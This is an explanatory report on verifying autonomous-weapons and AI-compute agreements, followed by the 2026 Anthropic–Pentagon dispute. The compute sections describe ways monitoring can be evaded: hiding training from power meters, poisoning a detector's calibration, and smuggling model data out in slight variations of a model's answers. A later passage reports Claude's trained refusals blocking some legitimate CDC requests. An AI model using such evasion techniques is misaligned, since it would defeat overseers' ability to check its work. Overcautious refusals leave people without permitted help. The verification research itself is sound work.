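A frigate's crew can measure how close a drone boat comes, but they can't tell whether a person or a program chose its course. A ban on weapons that pick their own targets would be hard to verify for the same reason. Since at least 2013, researchers have been proposing ways to supply the missing evidence that would let each state keep its software secret. Some proposals would have armies record every attack in a form they cannot later alter. Others would monitor the chips and data centres that AI runs on. No arms treaty uses either method yet.

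### A sealed record of each attack

Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, ruled out software inspection as impractical and too intrusive. They proposed that a treaty require a person to choose each target and require each state to keep evidence that a person had done so. Inspectors would then check what people did with the weapon instead of what its software could do.

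The operator's console would contain a recorder called a "glass box", because everyone would know its hardware and software. When the operator orders an attack, the state would keep a record of the moments before. This record would include the video and other information the operator saw, a view of the operator's hands on the controls, the commands the console received, and codes for the operator and the responsible commander. The codes could be on physical keys that the weapon needs to work. The glass box would store only a short fingerprint of the record and the time of the order.

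A second glass box on the weapon would detect the shot, record the time and store a fingerprint of the weapon's data. It would also receive the console's fingerprint by radio. Inspectors could later confirm that the order came before the shot and that the weapon was in contact with that console. An organisation set up by the treaty would collect the fingerprints on periodic visits and check that the boxes still worked. If an attack looked suspicious, the organisation could ask to see only the record of that attack.

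The scheme suits the strict rule that Gubrud and Altmann wanted, which required a human decision for every use of force except in defences against missiles and shells that leave no time for one. Commanders would have to judge targets without relying on a machine's assessment. Gubrud and Altmann also complained that the 2012 version of the US directive never made clear what "selecting" a target involves, such as whether an operator must place a cursor on it or only say "Go".

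The Geneva report of September 2026 requires much less, since an army could follow it and still launch a munition that selects which tank to attack. Sealed records could help even in that case if they preserved the munition's orders about what to look for, where, and for how long. If the munition hit a tractor by mistake, the army could not secretly rewrite those limits before investigating its own strike.

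### How the fingerprint works

The fingerprint comes from a cryptographic hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length. The same file always gives the same string, and changing a single bit of the file gives a different one. Nobody knows a practical way to reconstruct the file from the string, or to make a second file that matches it. If a state deposits a fingerprint on Monday and opens the record on Friday, inspectors can run the function on the record. If the result matches the fingerprint, the record has not changed since Monday.

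Gubrud and Altmann describe a plain hash of the record. Cryptographers would normally add a secret random number:

c = H(record, random number)

Here H is the hash function and c is the fingerprint that the state deposits. To open a record, the state hands over the record and its random number, and inspectors recalculate c.

The random number protects records that a rival could guess. Suppose a record contains only the operator's code, the type of target and the time of firing to the second. With 1,000 operators, 100 types of target and 86,400 seconds in a day, there are 8.64 billion possible records. A good graphics card can hash billions of short inputs a second, so a rival who obtained the fingerprint could soon find the record that produced it. A long random number makes this search infeasible. The 2013 design was fairly safe without a random number because nobody could guess several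 minutes of video, but a short list of orders would need one.

Anyone who broke into the database would learn how often a state's weapons attacked and when, because each fingerprint comes with a time stamp. Gubrud and Altmann expected an intruder to find only "strings of gibberish". States could limit what an intruder learns by depositing fingerprints in daily batches and keeping the exact times inside the sealed records.

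### Opening sixty records in a thousand

The 2013 proposal would open records only when there was evidence of a violation. Gubrud (2014) suggested in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?* that inspectors might also open a quota of records at random.

Suppose a state deposits fingerprints for 1,000 attacks in a year, and 50 of the records are false because software chose the target and someone invented the human decision. Inspectors pick 60 records at random. The probability that all 60 are genuine is

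950/1,000 × 949/999 × … × 891/941 ≈ 0.04

The inspectors therefore have about a 96 per cent chance of opening at least one false record, and the other 940 records stay secret.

Random checks are much better at detecting repeated falsification than a single false record. If only five of the 1,000 records were false, the chance of finding at least one would fall to 27 per cent, and if only one were false, it would fall to 6 per cent. Inspectors would have to open about 450 records to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of the five. A state that falsified one record to conceal a terrible mistake would therefore probably escape detection by random checks, though such a mistake is also the kind of event most likely to prompt a direct request for the record.

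### False records and missing ones

The 96 per cent figure holds only if inspectors recognise a false record when they open it. The fingerprint proves only that nobody altered the record after the state deposited it, so a state could stage the scene beforehand, with an officer pressing a button that does nothing. The inspectors' chance of catching at least one forgery would drop to about 79 per cent if they spotted only half of the forgeries they opened, and to 26 per cent if they spotted one in ten.

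Gubrud and Altmann admit that it is hard to prove a particular person gave a command. Their keys, cameras and paired boxes make forgery harder because several recordings must agree. But a genuine recording could show an officer approving a target every three seconds without reading anything. The treaty would need to specify how much information and time the officer must have, and the inspectors would need enough military experience to judge whether the officer used them.

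Civilian auditors have a similar problem with AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, describes an invented company that claims a person approves every email its agent sends outside the firm. The agent's log shows that a user clicked to confirm one email, but the separate server that issues permissions has no approval for it, which contradicts the claim. The example supports using separate recorders, since a console's log is weak evidence about the person operating it. Zhao also points out that even if all the logs agreed, they could not show what the approver understood.

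An unreported strike is a more serious problem because it leaves no fingerprint to open. Zhao proves, in a formal model, that protecting a log against tampering cannot establish that the log is complete. Proving completeness requires an independent record of every relevant action. In the email example, a mail gateway logs each message as it leaves the firm, but armies have no equivalent.

The glass box on the weapon would do part of this job, but only on weapons that the state has registered. It would also work better on a drone that returns than on a loitering munition, which destroys the box when it explodes. Inspectors could compare the fingerprints with ammunition stocks. If a depot held 500 munitions in January and 380 in June, but the state had deposited only 100 fingerprints, the state would have to explain the other 20 munitions. However, these inspections would reveal how many munitions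 an army has left, which few armies would want a rival to know.

Outsiders can supply some of the missing evidence. Suppose satellite images, wreckage and witnesses establish that a state's drone struck a village at about 14:10. If the state has no fingerprint for that time, it must deny the strike or admit that it broke the reporting rule. This works best when only one side flies that type of drone, because a denial would be more believable if both armies used the same cheap models.

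### Counting chips instead of attacks

Other proposals rely on monitoring computing power, or compute. Training a leading AI model takes thousands of specialised chips running for months. Inspectors can count these chips because they are physical objects that somebody has to make, ship, power and cool.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account, based on interviews with 18 specialists and a review of earlier research. It divides verification into four parts. A verifier has to establish that declared models and their outputs came from the declared work, that those models have the properties the rules require, that known data centres do nothing undeclared, and that no large collection of chips is hidden elsewhere. A cheat would exploit the weakest part, so even perfect monitoring of known sites achieves little if a rival can hide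 another one.

They propose six "layers" of verification, each of which could eventually cover all four parts, so that if one failed the others would remain.

| Layer | What it would show | What it could expose | What is not ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | Which code and models a chip ran | Models, data and code, if the security fails | Chips that rival states can both trust; older ones may need replacing |
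| Network taps | Whether data moving between chips matches the declared work | The data itself, unless its analysis stays confidential | Devices that both sides have vetted, and methods of analysis |
| Power meters and other sensors | Whether a site did more computing than it declared | Code and data, when inspectors repeat declared work | Tamper-proof equipment and computers that both sides trust |
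| Whistleblowers | False declarations and hidden sites | Whatever the informant knows | Little technology needed, but informants need protection |
| Interviews with staff | Contradictions between accounts | Trade and military secrets | A dependable way to detect lies |
| National intelligence | Hidden sites, purchases and plans | Whatever an agency manages to collect | Evidence that other countries can check |

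States will probably be able to evade the three technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. The other three could start with little preparation, but nobody knows how well they would work against a determined state.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest verifying the location of chips first. Inspectors could visit data centres now, count the chips and install cameras to check that none are removed. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also rates physical inspection as usable today, although it takes a lot of labour and cannot be continuous. Future chips might report their location by answering signals from servers around the world, since the delay before each answer limits how far the chip can be from the server. Each chip would sign its answers with a secret key, and anyone who extracted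 the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else.

Inspectors would next need to know what the chips did. Scher and Thiergart describe "compute accounting", which resembles a financial audit. Suppose a data centre runs 10,000 chips for 90 days, or 21.6 million chip-hours. The operator declares what it used the chips for, and inspectors repeat samples of that work on a computer that both sides trust. If they can account for 95 per cent of the total, about 1.1 million chip-hours remain unexplained, which is too few for a forbidden training run that needs 5 million.

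A state could still split the training run between several sites, so Scher and Thiergart think inspectors may have to monitor fairly small data centres too, or limit the connections between groups of chips so that the chips can run a model for users but not train one together. They think most of the methods they review are years from use, although physical access can often make up for missing technology.

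### Chips that nobody has located

New chips are easier to track than old ones. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines, Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, and three firms supply the high-speed memory. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reviews eight proposals for AI agreements and argues that inspectors at these few companies could follow every new chip to a registered site.

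Chips already in use are a bigger problem. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. But the facilities it has identified house only 15 per cent of the total. Epoch looked only for large sites in public sources, so a fuller search would find more, but Koopmanschap and Barten still expect around a million chips to remain unaccounted for.

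Satellites can find a data centre with about 10,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, because it draws some 10 megawatts and needs unusually large cooling equipment for the size of its building. A site with 1,000 chips uses the same kind of cooling as a hospital or hotel, and 100 chips fit inside a 12-metre container. In one test, an image classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. These results apply to sites that nobody tried to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten would not rule out that a state concealing its data centres could have a secret site with 100,000 chips.

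### What the 2026 experiments found

Researchers began to test and design some of the missing equipment in 2026. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) found that a power meter reveals little, even though every calculation uses energy. The energy per operation depends on the number format and even on the numbers themselves. An operator can therefore do the declared work with less energy and use the energy saved for secret work.

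They measured these costs on Nvidia A100 chips and calculated the most hidden work that a meter could miss, as a multiple of what the chip could do in the declared format. If the declared work uses a share h of the chip's capacity, the energy reading allows hidden work of up to

h × (2.19 − 1.10) / 0.51 + 0.26

The declared work uses between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules per operation, hidden work can use as little as 0.51, and the 0.26 reflects uncertainty about how much power the chip uses when idle. The hidden work must also fit into the remaining time, 1 − h. It can run twice as fast in a simpler number format, so this limit is 2 × (1 − h). The two limits meet at 1.16 when h is 0.42, so in the worst case a meter could miss more computing than the chip would do if it spent the whole period on declared work.

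That is a theoretical ceiling. In an actual attack, the researchers hid work equal to 41 per cent of capacity without raising the energy reading above what the declared work alone might use. If inspectors could repeat the declared work and knew the chip's clock speed, the ceiling would fall to 34 per cent, but no available method can establish the clock speed reliably. With further assumptions about the hidden work, the ceiling falls to 6 per cent.

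Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, had better results by checking for unfamiliar activity on the chip. A probe clamped to the chip's power supply first recorded the current during permitted work. A program then raised an alarm whenever the current looked different. On the test day, the program caught all 188 episodes of training hidden within permitted work, usually within about three seconds, and gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

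The test involved one chip and a small model, and the hidden training did not adapt to the detector. An operator could sabotage the method by training while inspectors recorded calibration data. Adding 90 seconds of training to 28 minutes of this data made the detector miss one kind of disguised training completely, without any sign of a fault. Inspectors would have to supervise the recordings and then run secret test workloads to check that the detector still worked. An alarm would show only that the work was undeclared, and someone would still have to find out whether it was forbidden.

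A third project applies the idea of sealed records to a whole data centre. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) presents a design for a device that hashes all the data going in and out. The operator keeps the data and the inspectors receive only the hashes. The operator can monitor the line to the inspectors through a passive splitter in the optical fibre to confirm that only hashes get through. Inspectors can later pick hashes at random and have a secure facility check the data behind them. If one record in 1,000 is false, 3,200 checks have a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one false record, however many records there are.

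Cankaya and colleagues have not built the device yet but expect a demonstration version to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. Its main weakness is that an operator could hide data in slight variations of a model's ordinary answers. They estimate that the operator of a data centre with 200,000 chips could smuggle out 40 megabits a second this way, enough to steal a one-terabyte model in under three days or a 100-megabyte image-recognition program in 20 seconds.

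### Whistleblowers and spies

Human sources can reveal what sensors miss, including why somebody built a system. Their value depends heavily on how many people know the secret. Suppose each person who knows about a violation has an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year. The chance that at least one reports it that year is 95 per cent if 300 people know and 10 per cent if ten do. Human sources are therefore more likely to expose the illicit training of a leading model, which needs a large staff, than an illegal targeting mode that a handful of engineers might be able to give a drone.

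The history of biological weapons supports only modest expectations for verification. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, and after signing it the Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. Western governments had suspicions but no detailed inside account until Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist, defected to Britain in 1989.

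Informants can also lie. An Iraqi defector known as "Curveball" told German intelligence that Iraq had mobile laboratories for biological weapons. American officials used the story to argue for war in 2003, and he later admitted making it up. A treaty that relied on informants would need a way to test their claims before governments acted on them.

Baker and colleagues propose programmes that encourage staff to report narrowly defined violations in private. A company employee might use one, but a soldier who told foreign inspectors about a secret weapon would risk a trial for treason. Governments would have to agree in advance not to punish such reports, which would be hard for an army to accept. Spying needs no such agreement, but an agency may be unable to publish its evidence without exposing its source, so other countries would have to trust its claims without seeing the evidence.

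### Drones need very little compute

Compute monitoring has limited use against autonomous weapons because their software can be small. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that small-scale AI may often be enough for narrow military purposes, and they designed their six layers for much larger projects.

Military software could need far less computation to train than the proposed limits would catch. ResNet-50, a popular image-recognition network from 2015, takes about 3 × 10¹⁸ operations to train, which a single modern chip can do within a day. Software that recognises tanks in a drone's camera feed could be of similar size. Four of the agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed would prohibit training runs above thresholds between 10²⁴ and 10²⁷ operations. The lowest threshold for monitoring is 10²², still more than 3,000 times what ResNet-50 needs. The unexplained 1.1 million chip-hours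 in the earlier accounting example would be enough to train 45,000 such networks, even if each took a full day on one chip.

Lower thresholds would not solve this. Kimpson's probe detected the training of a fairly small model, so a monitored chip can reveal small projects. But nobody could put a probe on every computer that can train an image recogniser, and the finished program would fit on a memory card.

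Compute monitoring suits the large language models that armies use to summarise intelligence or compare plans. It could show that a state had trained such a model, or that it had carried out agreed safety tests first. A rule could also restrict the use of weapons data in training. But monitoring could not show whether an officer had used a permitted model to pick a target, and the computing needed to adapt an existing model for a few hundred officers might be too small to notice.

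Fujimoto and Benz would monitor only the compute used for military AI, which they hope would avoid the objections to monitoring all advanced AI. They suspect that computing power is more closely linked to danger in military systems than in AI generally, and want researchers to test this. They make the proposal in a position paper, so there are no results yet. The idea is more plausible for planning and command software than for drones. It also assumes that inspectors can tell which chips are military, but a ministry could train its model in a commercial data centre and then copy it to a base.

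Fujimoto and Benz compare the problem of verifying limits on military AI with the Biological Weapons Convention, whose members have negotiated for decades without agreeing on a formal system for checking compliance. Both governments and private companies work in biology, the necessary skills have spread around the world, and most of the technology has peaceful uses. They expect limits on military AI to be even harder to verify.

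### Secrecy, cost and civilian users

The schemes differ most in whom they burden. Sealed records affect armed forces and almost nobody else, while compute monitoring affects companies whose customers have no connection to weapons.

| Scheme | Most likely to detect | What stays secret | Main cost | Burden on civilians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed attack records | Altered records and routine false reporting | Software and unopened records | Recorders on consoles and weapons, plus regular visits | Almost none |
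| Chip tracking and site inspections | Large undeclared data centres | Models and data | Inspectors, and tracking from the factory onwards | Falls on owners of many chips |
| Monitoring inside data centres | Large undeclared computing jobs | Models and data, if the equipment works as planned | New devices and trusted facilities | Falls on cloud companies, and possibly on users' privacy |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Programmes with many staff | Most technical details | Low | Pressure on employees |
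| National intelligence | Hidden sites and large weapons tests | Depends on the target's security | Agencies that already exist | Possible surveillance |

High thresholds exempt most civilian users from monitoring. Baker and colleagues exclude anything smaller than thousands of advanced chips working for months, which leaves out nearly every university, hospital and small company. They accept that this misses some dangerous uses but see the high threshold as a limit on government overreach. One proposal in Koopmanschap and Barten's review would start monitoring at just 16 H100s, which would cover many university laboratories. Thresholds may have to fall over time, because better methods let developers get the same abilities from less computing.

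Customers of large data centres would still face some privacy risk. Under the design by Cankaya and colleagues, the operator has to keep everything it hashes for as long as the agreement requires, including people's questions to chatbots. Inspectors would see only hashes unless they challenged a record, in which case a secure facility would handle the contents. But the operator would hold a large archive of private conversations that it might otherwise have deleted, and hackers or its own government might want to read it.

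For a ban on autonomous weapons, sealed records seem more useful than compute monitoring because they concern the decision the ban covers. Compute monitoring makes more sense for a future agreement on very powerful models, though it would also have some military benefit. Neither requires exposing a weapon's code, so both partly avoid the trade-off between transparency and security. However, they would not catch a small secret programme that never declares its weapons.

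### A central authority under another name?

Gubrud and Altmann's proposal includes a treaty organisation that would register remotely operated weapons, set standards for recorders, visit military sites and investigate suspicious attacks. This organisation would be an international authority, but unlike a code-review authority, it would not read the software or decide which weapons a state may own. Most of the time it would store strings of characters that it could not interpret.

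Without a central database, two rivals could still exchange fingerprints directly, or every state could publish its own. The American company Surety began in 1995 to print a fingerprint of its customers' records in the *New York Times*, so that anyone with an old newspaper could check the records against it. Rivals also would not need an umpire to choose which records to open. Each would commit to a secret number, then both would reveal their numbers, and the combination would determine the selection. Cankaya and colleagues use a similar "coin flip" to stop either side from controlling the random numbers in their device.

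A compute-monitoring body that only kept a registry of chips would resemble a nuclear inspectorate, but it could be given much more power. Half of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed include kill switches in chips, and half would have an authority approve training runs in advance. An organisation with those powers could stop a company's work or disable a country's data centres, so it would be more intrusive than one that only read code. Baker and colleagues want several parties to approve any such action. Koopmanschap and Barten leave open who would run the system and settle disputes, which governments would probably want to know first.

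Someone also has to judge whether an opened record shows a genuine human decision, because a hash function cannot establish that. Two rivals could give the task to a joint commission of officers, similar to the annual reviews under the Incidents at Sea Agreement, but the members might disagree along national lines. A neutral panel could reach a verdict, but it would give outsiders more authority over military conduct.

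In wartime, inspectors would probably lose access to consoles and depots. States could still send fingerprints of their records by radio or publish them each day, and fingerprints deposited before a dispute would remain valid. A government could refuse to open a record until the war ended, or refuse altogether, but it could not replace the record with a more convenient one.

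## The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over permitted uses

A company that sells AI to an army can write rules for its use into the contract. These rules don't require a treaty or inspectors, but the customer must want the product enough to accept them. In 2026 the Pentagon stopped accepting the terms set by Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude language models. Anthropic refused to permit two military uses of Claude, and the Pentagon excluded the company from its supply chain.

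### Two forbidden uses

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Like other AI companies, Anthropic has a usage policy that lists what customers promise not to do with its models. The military version was looser than the public one. It allowed customers to analyse foreign intelligence, conduct offensive cyber operations and collect some kinds of intelligence, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). But it always "prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare".

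These limits allowed most military work. On an ordinary reading, officers could use Claude for logistics, planning or comparing possible targets, as long as people decided whether to attack. The surveillance limit protected only Americans, not the foreigners whom military intelligence mostly watches.

Before the dispute, the Pentagon's security agency cleared Anthropic for top-secret work after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 the department awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

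### From negotiation to blacklist

In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon wanted to add Claude to GenAI.mil, its internal AI platform, and asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two of them. From December, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged draft clauses with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services, which left Michael little room to compromise.

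Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, treating it as a danger to the armed forces, or he might instead invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs.

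Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" grant the access the Pentagon wanted. The next afternoon President Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defence. War with Iran began the following day, and the military reportedly kept using Claude in it.

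Hegseth made the formal determination on 3 March. No American company had received this label before. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received its notice, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close here" on contract language. The department's chief information officer then gave department offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

### What "any lawful use" permits

Under the "any lawful use" standard, a supplier accepts any use the law allows, and the Pentagon's own lawyers decide which uses are lawful. This standard has a practical advantage when a command system combines models from several companies, because a commander can hardly check each company's definition of autonomous warfare before using the system.

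But the law sets few specific limits on autonomous weapons. The 2023 directive on them is only department policy, so the defence secretary can change it without asking Congress. Trump ordered a rewrite of it just over three months after the dispute reached a crisis point.

Surveillance law has a similar gap. American agencies can buy location records and other personal data from commercial brokers without a warrant. An analyst could use such data to study a few people, but a language model could help compile profiles of millions. Amodei argued in the negotiations that AI "fundamentally changes what is possible with surveillance on Americans" and that existing law did not anticipate this. He also thought Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

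### What a supplier can see on a classified network

Anthropic had far less control over Claude than Hegseth's word "veto" suggests. The military ran a separate version called Claude Gov. The table compares Claude Gov with the commercial product and relies mainly on sworn statements by Anthropic that the government did not rebut.

| Control | Commercial Claude | Claude Gov on military systems |
|---|---|---|
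| Usage policy | Anthropic can look for breaches | Anthropic has only the customer's promise |
| Training | Makes the model refuse some requests | Does the same, but Anthropic cannot adjust it after delivery |
| Live monitoring | Can detect harmful use and sometimes block it | Records risk scores that Anthropic cannot read, and blocks nothing |
| Shutdown and updates | Anthropic controls both | Anthropic cannot shut the model down, and the military tests and approves any replacement |

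The military therefore judged its own compliance. Anthropic could not read the military's prompts, so it would have learned of a breach only from a leak, a contractor or the news. Asking questions was also risky. An Anthropic executive once asked another military supplier about Claude's use in an operation. Amodei later confirmed that the company had no objection, but Michael cited the question as evidence of hostility in his memorandum recommending the designation.

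Refusals trained into a model work without the customer's cooperation, but they are crude. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the commercial version of Claude refused some of the agency's requests, and Anthropic had to help arrange suitable access. Refusals would be harder to get right in a military model, because a model asked to rank vehicles by threat often cannot determine whether an officer will study the ranking or a program will use it to open fire.

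Claude Gov already records a risk score for each prompt. A better arrangement might be for a cleared inspector general to review these scores and investigate suspicious patterns, which wouldn't require giving Anthropic any military secrets. The scores would need to cover the two forbidden uses. The inspector would still work for the government, but at least someone other than the user would check whether the promise is kept.

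### Two laws and two courts

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. A district court in California heard the challenge to Trump's order, Hegseth's ban on contractors, and the designation under a defence procurement law. The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, heard the challenge under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018.

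On 26 March the California judge, Rita Lin, issued an injunction suspending the measures before her. Lin (2026) specified that the injunction "does not require the Department of War to use Anthropic's products", using the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. But on 8 April the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the other designation. According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial management of military procurement during a war.

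The final judgments disagreed about the facts as well as the law.

| Question | California court, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Why did the Pentagon act? | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Was Anthropic a supply-chain risk? | No, because the law concerns covert sabotage, not open bargaining | Yes, the Pentagon had "ample support" for thinking so |
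| Did the government break the law? | Yes, including the constitutional rights to free speech and due process | No, by two votes to one |

The D.C. Circuit's majority relied on the order of events, according to the extract in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). Anthropic had campaigned for limits on AI since its founding, yet the Pentagon had given it a large contract. Negotiations continued after Amodei published a long essay on AI weapons in January. The Pentagon acted only after he rejected its terms, so the majority concluded that "the nub of this dispute was contractual".

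Lin read the same events as a response to Anthropic's public criticism. The restrictions had been in force for two years without causing alarm, and the penalties came the day after Amodei's public statement of 26 February. Michael's memorandum also listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among his reasons. The timing doesn't show whether the refusal or the criticism prompted the penalties, because Amodei's statement contained both. The memorandum is better evidence of motive, and it supports Lin's reading at least in part.

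The other disagreement was about sabotage. Michael first declared that Anthropic might alter Claude or switch it off during an operation. After Anthropic explained that it had no access to deployed models, the government argued instead that the company might tamper with a future version before delivery. The D.C. Circuit found this plausible. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

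The Pentagon owns a copy of the model but has trouble inspecting it, as international inspectors would. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. A buyer who cannot inspect a product has to trust the seller, and a seller that disapproves of the buyer's plans has a motive to interfere. Yet the government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model. The government had no evidence of tampering, and a company planning secret sabotage would be foolish to announce its objections first.

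Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented in the D.C. Circuit because she thought the statute did not authorise the Pentagon's action. Frazier (2026) likewise argues in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that the majority relied on a dictionary even though Congress's own words described a narrower threat. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it.

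Both judgments can stand for now because they concern different laws. The Pentagon may keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work, but Lin ruled against the wider campaign to cut Anthropic off from civilian agencies and unrelated business. The government has been inconsistent. In April, news reports indicated that the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, had begun to deploy Anthropic's newer Mythos model, and in August Lin found that officials were still discussing further work with the company.

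### The president's answer to suppliers

NSPM-11, Trump's June memorandum, applies the lessons the administration drew from the dispute to every supplier. It bars companies from disabling or altering fielded systems without the government's approval. It also provides for ending agreements with companies that show a "pattern of conduct" at odds with government policy.

The ban on unapproved changes is reasonable. No army could rely on software that a company might switch off during a battle, and Anthropic said it could not do so anyway. A supplier could accept the ban and still forbid certain uses in its contract. But a company that discovered a dangerous fault would need permission to correct it, so the government would have to answer such requests quickly.

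The provision on conduct is more troubling because a "pattern" could include almost anything. Repeated failure to deliver working software is a good reason to end an agreement, but repeated criticism of the government is not, at least under Lin's reading of the Constitution. Officials could easily describe such criticism as a failure to deliver. A company that finds a weakness in its model might then hesitate to report it, and the armed forces would know less about what they were buying.

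### Who should set the limits?

One argument against letting Anthropic restrict military uses is that voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company. If Anthropic may forbid the use of its models for autonomous warfare, another supplier could forbid the use of its products to defend an ally it dislikes, and the armed forces would have to plan around executives' opinions. Thayer (2026) makes a version of this argument for the America First Policy Institute in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to an essential supplier keeping control over lawful military uses.

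The objection is stronger in wartime. Michael declared that Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to request an exception to one of the limits. A commander whose base is under attack from a swarm of drones cannot wait for a company's approval. Anthropic may have meant to be flexible, but its offer would have given the company a role in a military decision.

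Anthropic denied that it wanted such a role. Sarah Heck, its head of policy, said under oath that the company had offered to disclaim "any right to control or veto lawful Department of War operational decision-making", as quoted in *Anthropic vs DoW 6*. Amodei also repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. A company can have the right to refuse a sale while the government keeps its right to buy elsewhere. Lin accepted that the Pentagon could choose any supplier it liked, but objected to the penalties that went beyond that choice.

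The better argument for a supplier's limits is that the supplier knows how its product fails. Amodei told Michael that the proposed restrictions came from the company's understanding of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". An engine maker can refuse to certify an engine above a certain temperature for the same reason, but an air force can usually exceed that limit in an emergency and accept the risk, whereas Anthropic wanted a prohibition. A duty to disclose test results and failures would give commanders the same knowledge without letting the company decide which uses to allow.

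That reasoning supports the limit on weapons better than the one on surveillance. As Claude's developer, Anthropic has relevant evidence on the technical question of whether the model can reliably distinguish a soldier from a civilian. But how closely a government may watch its citizens is mainly a political question, and Anthropic has no special authority on it, though it is still entitled to refuse to help. If Congress wrote either limit into law, elected legislators would have chosen it, and it would bind every supplier's customers equally.

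### Rivals that accepted the Pentagon's terms

Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon "had many other vendors to choose from" who had never raised these concerns. The department had signed agreements with Google, OpenAI and xAI in July 2025, also worth up to $200 million each. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) found that all three companies agreed to build prototypes for purposes ranging from logistics to warfighting, and that all the contracts provided for the companies and the Pentagon to share information with each other. Obtaining these documents took a lawsuit under the Freedom of Information Act, and officials blacked out large parts of many of them, so a foreign government has even less chance of learning what an American supplier has forbidden.

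On 27 February, the day of Anthropic's deadline, OpenAI agreed to put its models on classified networks. It said in *Our agreement with The Department of War* that it had asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to all AI companies. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the agreement prohibited domestic mass surveillance and required human responsibility for the use of force, and that the Pentagon already reflected these principles in law and policy. By that description, OpenAI's limits are close to what the government already accepts, while Anthropic wanted its limits to apply even where the law allowed more. Amodei told his staff that the "safety layer" in OpenAI's deal was "safety theater", though as a competitor he was not a neutral judge.

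In 2018 Google let its contract for the targeting project Maven lapse after thousands of employees protested, and then promised not to develop AI for weapons. Other companies, including Palantir, continued the work on Maven. Google dropped the promise in February 2025.

With several capable suppliers, a limit lasts only if all of them insist on it. If four companies each have an independent 80 per cent chance of refusing a particular use, the chance that all four refuse is 0.8⁴, or 41 per cent. With ten companies it is 11 per cent. Their decisions are not really independent, and Anthropic's experience probably makes the others less likely to refuse. Anthropic told the California court that the full measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

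Replacing a supplier still takes time. In September, six months after the designation, the Pentagon was still preparing to finish moving its classified AI work to other companies by October, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). A supplier's refusal can therefore delay a use for some months and draw public attention to it. Trump's memorandum tells agencies to buy from several suppliers, which will shorten the delay next time.

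### Models that anyone can download

An army can also avoid suppliers altogether by using an open-weight model. The developer of such a model publishes its weights, the numbers it learned in training, so that anyone can run it on their own computers. The developer doesn't know who has a copy and cannot take one back. OpenAI released two open-weight models in August 2025 under the Apache licence, which doesn't ban military use.

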